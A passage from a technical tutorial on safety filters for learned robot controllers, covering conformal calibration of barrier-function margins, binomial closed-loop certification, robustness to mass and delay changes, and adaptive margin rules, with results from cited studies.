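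A margin around a badly wrong model can even cause the violation. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, construct a system with one state $x$ that must not become negative. The model assumes $\dot x = u$, but the real system follows $\dot x = -(1+x)u$, so a command moves it the opposite way. The original controller always sends $u = -0.3$, which moves the real system away from the limit, and every run is safe. With a target of 90 percent coverage over two seconds, calibration on these safe runs gives a margin of about 1.34. The filter then requires

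$$u \ge 1.34 - 0.5x.$$

This pushes $x$ up in the model but down in reality. From any starting point between 0 and 1, the system crosses the limit in less than 0.7 seconds, and a larger margin would make it cross sooner.

The example is extreme, but the quadrotor model with the reversed motor had the same fault. A designer should therefore check the sign and size of each actuator's estimated effect against physics before calibrating any margin.

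### Updating the margin between batches of episodes

The margin determines the filter's corrections, the corrections determine which states the machine visits, and those states determine the model error that the margin has to cover. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues handle this circular dependence by adding an allowance for how much the next change of margin can itself increase the error. They run a batch of episodes with the present margin $r_j$ and calculate the bound $q_j$ that covers the chosen share of episodes. The next margin must satisfy

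$$r_{j+1} \ge q_j + \kappa\,|r_{j+1} - r_j|,$$

where $\kappa$ bounds how much the largest error in an episode can change for each unit of change in the margin. Suppose the present margin is 0.05, $q_j$ is 0.03 and $\kappa$ is 0.3. Setting the next margin to 0.03 would be too hasty, because the filter would then behave differently and the errors could grow. The rule gives 0.035. If $q_j$ were 0.06, it would give 0.064.

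The proof that the margin settles near a stable value requires $\kappa$ to be below one third. The general formula for $\kappa$ grows exponentially with episode length, so a bound for long episodes has to be estimated from data. The update rule also assumes that only the margin changes between batches. In reinforcement learning the policy changes too, so the allowance would also have to cover that change, which is difficult when one update can alter the policy's actions in many states.

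### Which errors matter

Low coverage is less dangerous if the misses happen far from the limit. Suppose $h$ is 1 m, $\eta$ is 0.2 and the condition margin $\rho$ is 0.01 m. The filter then requires a predicted $h$ of at least 0.81 m after one step. If the policy's action leads to a predicted 0.95 m, which is 0.14 m more than required, the barrier condition still holds unless the prediction is too high by more than 0.15 m. A prediction that is too high by 0.02 m counts as a miss because the error exceeds $\rho$, but the barrier condition still holds.

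Kushwaha and Biron call a step near active if the surplus is smaller than the margin. With their filtered version of soft actor-critic, a common learning algorithm, at most 3 percent of the quadrotors' steps were near active, and the barrier condition failed on at most 0.1 percent of steps. On Walker 69 percent of steps were near active, and on HalfCheetah 99 percent, because these robots earn their reward by running close to the speed limit. Although coverage on those steps was high, at 0.97 for Walker and 0.95 for HalfCheetah, the condition still failed on 1.9 and 4.8 percent of all steps.

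The maze test of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues shows the same difference between coverage and safety. A simulated point had to pass 17 round obstacles, and the target was for the largest model error to stay within the margin on 90 percent of runs. It did so on only 66.8 percent of runs with a margin calibrated once, 87.2 percent with one recalculated after each batch without the extra allowance, and 99.8 percent with their rule. None of the three methods had a collision.

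Coverage helps identify a bad model but is a poor measure of risk. A designer should calculate coverage separately for the steps near the limit and report how many such steps there were.

### Certifying the closed loop

Another way to measure risk is to run the finished policy with its filter and count unsafe episodes. Calibrating single steps and adding up their risks is impractical because it needs too many recordings. A 30-second episode of the corridor robot has 600 steps, so keeping the total risk at 5 percent would require a chance of a miss of at most 0.05/600 on each step. Conformal calibration would then need at least 11,999 recordings to give a finite margin for one limit, and the result would still apply only to the policy that made the recordings.

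Kushwaha and Biron test whole episodes instead:

1. Fix the acceptable risk $\alpha$, the error probability $\delta$, the number of episodes $n$ and an ordered list of candidate margins, before collecting any test data.
2. Run $n$ new episodes with the first candidate and count the unsafe ones, $k$.
3. Calculate $p = P(\text{Binomial}(n,\alpha) \le k)$, the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer unsafe episodes if the true risk were exactly $\alpha$.
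4. If $p \le \delta$, the candidate passes, and the next one gets its own $n$ new episodes. Stop at the first candidate that fails and use the last one that passed.

For a risk of 5 percent and a confidence of 95 percent, $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are both 0.05. If no episode is unsafe, $p$ is $0.95^n$. This is 0.051 for 58 episodes and 0.048 for 59, so passing the test takes at least 59 episodes.

| Episodes | Most unsafe episodes allowed | $p$ at that number |
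|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 0.049 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.037 |
| 200 | 4 | 0.026 |
| 300 | 8 | 0.034 |

A good policy is more likely to pass a longer test. A policy with a true risk of 1 percent per episode has only a 55 percent chance of getting through 59 episodes without a failure, but it will almost certainly have no more than 8 failures in 300.

Testing several margins does not require a stricter threshold for each. The procedure can return a margin with a risk above 5 percent only if the first such margin on the list passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5 percent. This holds without any assumption about the model, but every candidate must be tested on new episodes because each margin produces its own closed loop.

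*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems* also scores whole runs of a fixed policy, and *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) gives a miss rate of $(k+1)/(N+1)$ for $k$ unsafe runs in $N$, or 1.7 percent when all 59 runs are safe. This figure is an average over all the test sets the designer might have drawn, so it is not necessarily stronger than the binomial test's result, which gives 95 percent confidence for the one test the designer ran.

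### What passed, and at what cost

Kushwaha and Biron tested margins of 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0 times the reference margin, using 300 episodes for each. Of 80 policies trained with the filter, 68 passed, and none of those 68 was unsafe in more than 4.0 percent of 200 further episodes. On CartPole, the conditions could not all be satisfied at the largest margin, so the procedure stopped before it reached a workable one. They then fixed a shorter list of margins and tested it on new episodes. All the CartPole policies passed, but the extra attempt doubled the permitted error probability to 10 percent.

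The 12 policies without a certificate were all quadrotor policies trained with another algorithm, proximal policy optimisation. The paper attributes this to their true risks of about 7 and 3 percent, which are too close to the 5 percent limit to distinguish from it in 300 episodes. That explains the 3 percent cases, which might pass a longer test, but a policy with a 7 percent risk should fail however many episodes the designer runs.

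All the quadrotor and CartPole policies trained with soft actor-critic passed with a margin of zero, but they may still have needed a margin during training. The quadrotor policies had learned to stay far enough from the limits that they were nearly safe with the filter switched off, which an untrained policy has not yet learned to do.

The two running robots needed one to four times their deployed margins. Before that increase, 80 percent of Walker's episodes and 28 percent of HalfCheetah's were unsafe. Walker's share was about the same as without any filter. After the increase, 0.1 percent of each robot's episodes were unsafe. Walker lost most of its return with the larger margin, as described in the discussion of costs, and HalfCheetah's return fell from 2,710 to 1,878.

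The test also works for policies that learned without a filter. Of 120 such policies, 78 passed as they were and 114 passed with a filter added. The filter barely reduced the return on CartPole and the quadrotors. For runners trained with no safety term, it reduced the return from 7,267 to 543, so a policy can be certifiably safe but useless for its task.

### What the certificate does not cover

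The certificate holds only for the fixed policy and margin that were tested, and only for the starting states and environment used in the test. Any further training invalidates it. So does changing the margin, so any automatic margin adjustment has to be switched off.

The test covers only the violations the designer chose to count. On the three-dimensional quadrotor, no episode broke a limit that the filter protected. However, the quadrotor broke speed, angle or rotation limits for which the filter had no barrier in 6.3 percent of steps when holding position and 12.6 percent when following a path. Training with a Lagrange multiplier for all the limits reduced both figures to 0.0 percent.

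Safety during training needs separate evidence. With the filter, the two-dimensional quadrotor had 5.7 violations per 1,000 training steps while learning to follow a path, compared with 13.8 for a learner with a fixed penalty and 24.5 for one with a Lagrange multiplier. The filter reduced violations, but none of the three runs would have met a hard limit.

A 5 percent risk of hitting the wall in each episode is high. With 30-second episodes, it allows the corridor robot an average of one collision every ten minutes. Bounding the risk at 1 percent takes 299 episodes without a failure, or two and a half hours of driving, and bounding it at 0.1 percent takes 2,995 episodes, or about 25 hours. These tests are practical in a simulator. On the real robot, the designer would do better to put a foam wall in front of the real wall and to include full-speed approaches that the trained policy would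 not choose.

### Changing the machine

A nominal test is little evidence of how a policy will perform with a heavier load or a slower link, so Kushwaha and Biron repeated their evaluation with five changes: a delay of one step, a constant offset in the commands, 5 percent more mass, 5 percent less mass, and a constant downward force of 3 percent of the weight. They left the policies and filters as they were.

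The filtered quadrotors trained with soft actor-critic had no unsafe episodes under the delay, the offset or the downward force. With 5 percent more mass, every episode was unsafe for the filtered three-dimensional quadrotor, the unfiltered learner and the learner with a Lagrange multiplier. The learner with a fixed penalty did somewhat better, with 65 percent of episodes unsafe when holding position and 73 percent when following a path.

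To find out whether the learned model caused the failures, they replaced it with the simulator's own physical model at the nominal mass. Its errors in normal operation were 10 to 1,000 times smaller, but it was still wrong for a quadrotor of a different mass, and the heavier quadrotor still failed in every episode. The physical model clearly helped only when the lighter quadrotor was holding its position, where the share of unsafe episodes fell from 26 to 4 percent.

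They attribute the failures to the limited thrust and the extra load, which uses up half the thrust available for corrections. A further test suggests that the size of the margin mattered too. In this test, 19 of 20 quadrotor policies passed certification on a random mixture of normal episodes and the five changes. On the three-dimensional quadrotor, the passing margins were two to eight times the reference value. These margins cut unsafe episodes in the mixture from 19.3 to 1.0 percent and left between 0 and 16 percent of the episodes with the extra load unsafe. So the quadrotor could usually carry the load safely, but not with a margin set for its normal weight. The average return rose slightly, from 184 to 188, because fewer episodes failed.

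A mixture can also hide a serious weakness. If the six conditions have equal shares and five are perfectly safe, 30 percent of the heavy-load episodes could fail while the overall risk stays at 5 percent. A robot that will carry its full load all day should therefore pass the test with a full load in every episode.

Some changes make the policy unsafe whatever the margin. On CartPole, a delay of one step made about a third of all the episodes in the mixture unsafe, and no margin passed the test. The remedy there is to shorten the delay or predict across it.

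### Margins that adjust during operation

*Adaptive conformal inference* avoids the need for a fixed data set by correcting the margin after every step. The software keeps a list of past errors and sets the margin so that a share $\alpha_t$ of them exceeded it. Then it updates the share:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - e_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is the target share of misses, $\lambda$ is the step size, and $e_t$ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = \lambda = 0.05$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0475, which widens the margin. Every covered step raises it by 0.0025. If $\alpha_t$ falls to zero or below, the software uses the widest possible margin or hands over to the backup controller.

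Kushwaha and Biron used a similar rule, which changes the margin directly, while training the two running robots, and froze the margin afterwards. With a fixed margin, 31.9 percent of steps would have exceeded the speed limit on Walker, instead of 2.4 percent, and 72.3 percent on HalfCheetah, instead of 0.0 percent. For a model that stays poor, the adjustment was therefore the most important part of the safeguard. But the same policies still had a violation in 80 percent of episodes on Walker and 28 percent on HalfCheetah, even though HalfCheetah's violation rate per step rounds to zero.

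The guarantee has the same weakness. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, state how far the average miss rate over $T$ steps can be from its target:

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\, 1-\alpha_1) + \lambda}{T\lambda}.$$

With $\alpha_1 = \alpha = \lambda = 0.05$, the right-hand side is $20/T$. Over an episode of 600 steps, the bound allows a miss rate of up to 8.3 percent, or 50 misses, and does not restrict when they happen. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes coverage averaged over a stream of data as a weaker guarantee than ordinary coverage.

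The margin can shrink while the model is accurate and then be too small when the model gets worse. Suppose the corridor robot drives slowly for ten seconds and the model makes no large errors. The 200 covered steps raise $\alpha_t$ from 0.05 to 0.55, so the margin shrinks to a value that more than half of the past errors exceeded. The policy then accelerates towards a wall, where the model is worse. It can take up to 12 misses in a row before $\alpha_t$ drops below zero. In those 0.6 seconds, the robot covers 0.6 m at 1 m/s, which is more than its whole margin of 0.51 m.

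### Severity, switching thresholds and soft limits

The basic rule also reacts in the same way to a harmless miss and to a crash. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, replace $e_t$ with

$$L_t = e_t\,(1 + \beta c_t),$$

where $c_t$ is the severity of a violation on a scale from 0 to 1. With $\beta = 4$, the worst violation counts five times as much as a miss without a violation, so the margin widens faster after it. If a command that satisfies the filter's condition always exists, the long-run share of violations stays at or below $\alpha$ and their average severity at or below $\alpha/\beta$.

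In a simulation of a car climbing a hill, with a target of 10 percent, a rule that responds to the severity of violations reduced violating steps from 6.0 to 1.5 percent and their average cost by almost four fifths, but task performance fell a little. In another simulation, the system recovered after one violation under this rule, while the standard rule allowed ten over the same period. The severity-based rule could still respond only after one violation had happened.

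Huriot and colleagues adjust the threshold at which a learned backup policy takes over. Their filter predicts a safety value for each proposed action, compares it with the value calculated one step later, and raises the threshold if its predictions have been too optimistic. They tested it against a fixed threshold on a simulated car that had to avoid obstacles using camera images. In the harder of two environments, unsafe steps per 1,000 fell from 140 to between 20 and 54, depending on the chosen miss rate. At the strictest setting, the car reached 0.8 goals per run, against 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 5.9 without a filter.

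"Unsafe" here means that the learned safety value was negative, not necessarily that there was a collision. The corrections also rely mostly on that value, so the filter could miss a danger that the value consistently fails to reflect. Huriot and colleagues call their guarantee soft and treat early violations as feedback that makes the filter more cautious.

When violating a limit only costs money, a controller can search for the cheapest margin. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty* for a simulated bioreactor whose product loses its value if one component falls below 35 percent. Their software tries a slightly larger and a slightly smaller margin, averages the cost of each over 48 samples, or four hours, and moves towards the cheaper one. The margin started at zero and settled at 0.026, for a limit of 1.67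 on the cells' glucose consumption. The average cost fell from 1.34 without the filter to 0.53.

The search then stops, and a monitor restarts it if the average cost changes by more than 10 percent. When the disturbances became 30 percent smaller, the monitor restarted the search, and the margin shrank to 0.021. This design is sensible for a factory that can discard some product but would be bad for the corridor, because the search finds the edge by sometimes going too near it.

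### When to widen, shrink or leave the margin

All these adaptive rules learn from misses, so they cannot replace a margin that has to hold from the first approach, but they can usefully supplement one. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a filter that lowers the permitted risk when a warning index rises above 1 and never raises it above the starting value. Its protection depends on the quality of the risk estimate, but an error in the adjustment cannot leave the threshold looser than it was at the start. Similarly, the corridor robot's software could be allowed to increase the margin while the robot is moving, but never to reduce it below 0.51 m.

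| Observation | Response |
|---|---|
| A braking test gives 1.5 m/s² instead of at least 1.6 | Stop, and widen the margin by 2 cm before the next run |
| Coverage falls near the wall after a policy update | Pause training, check the actuators' estimated effects and refit the model with more excitation |
| A wider margin would need more correction than the motors can provide | Keep the margin and lower the speed cap, or improve the model |
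| One reading is far outside the usual range | Find the cause before changing the margin, because it may be a sensor or software fault |
| No misses for an hour in the middle of the corridor | Change nothing, because these steps did not test the margin |
| New tests under the worst load and battery show stronger brakes | Shrink the margin between runs and repeat the closed-loop test |

Shrinking the margin requires much stronger evidence than widening it. Suppose the log contains 300 approaches and the brakes never delivered less than 1.8 m/s². Using that figure instead of 1.6 would shorten the margin by 3.5 cm. But 300 such approaches only show, with 95 percent confidence, that weaker braking occurs in fewer than about 1 percent of approaches under the same conditions. If the robot approaches a wall every ten seconds, weaker braking could still occur once every 17 minutes. The log also doesn't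 cover heavier loads or older batteries, so the designer should keep the 1.6 figure until a braking test under those conditions gives a better number.
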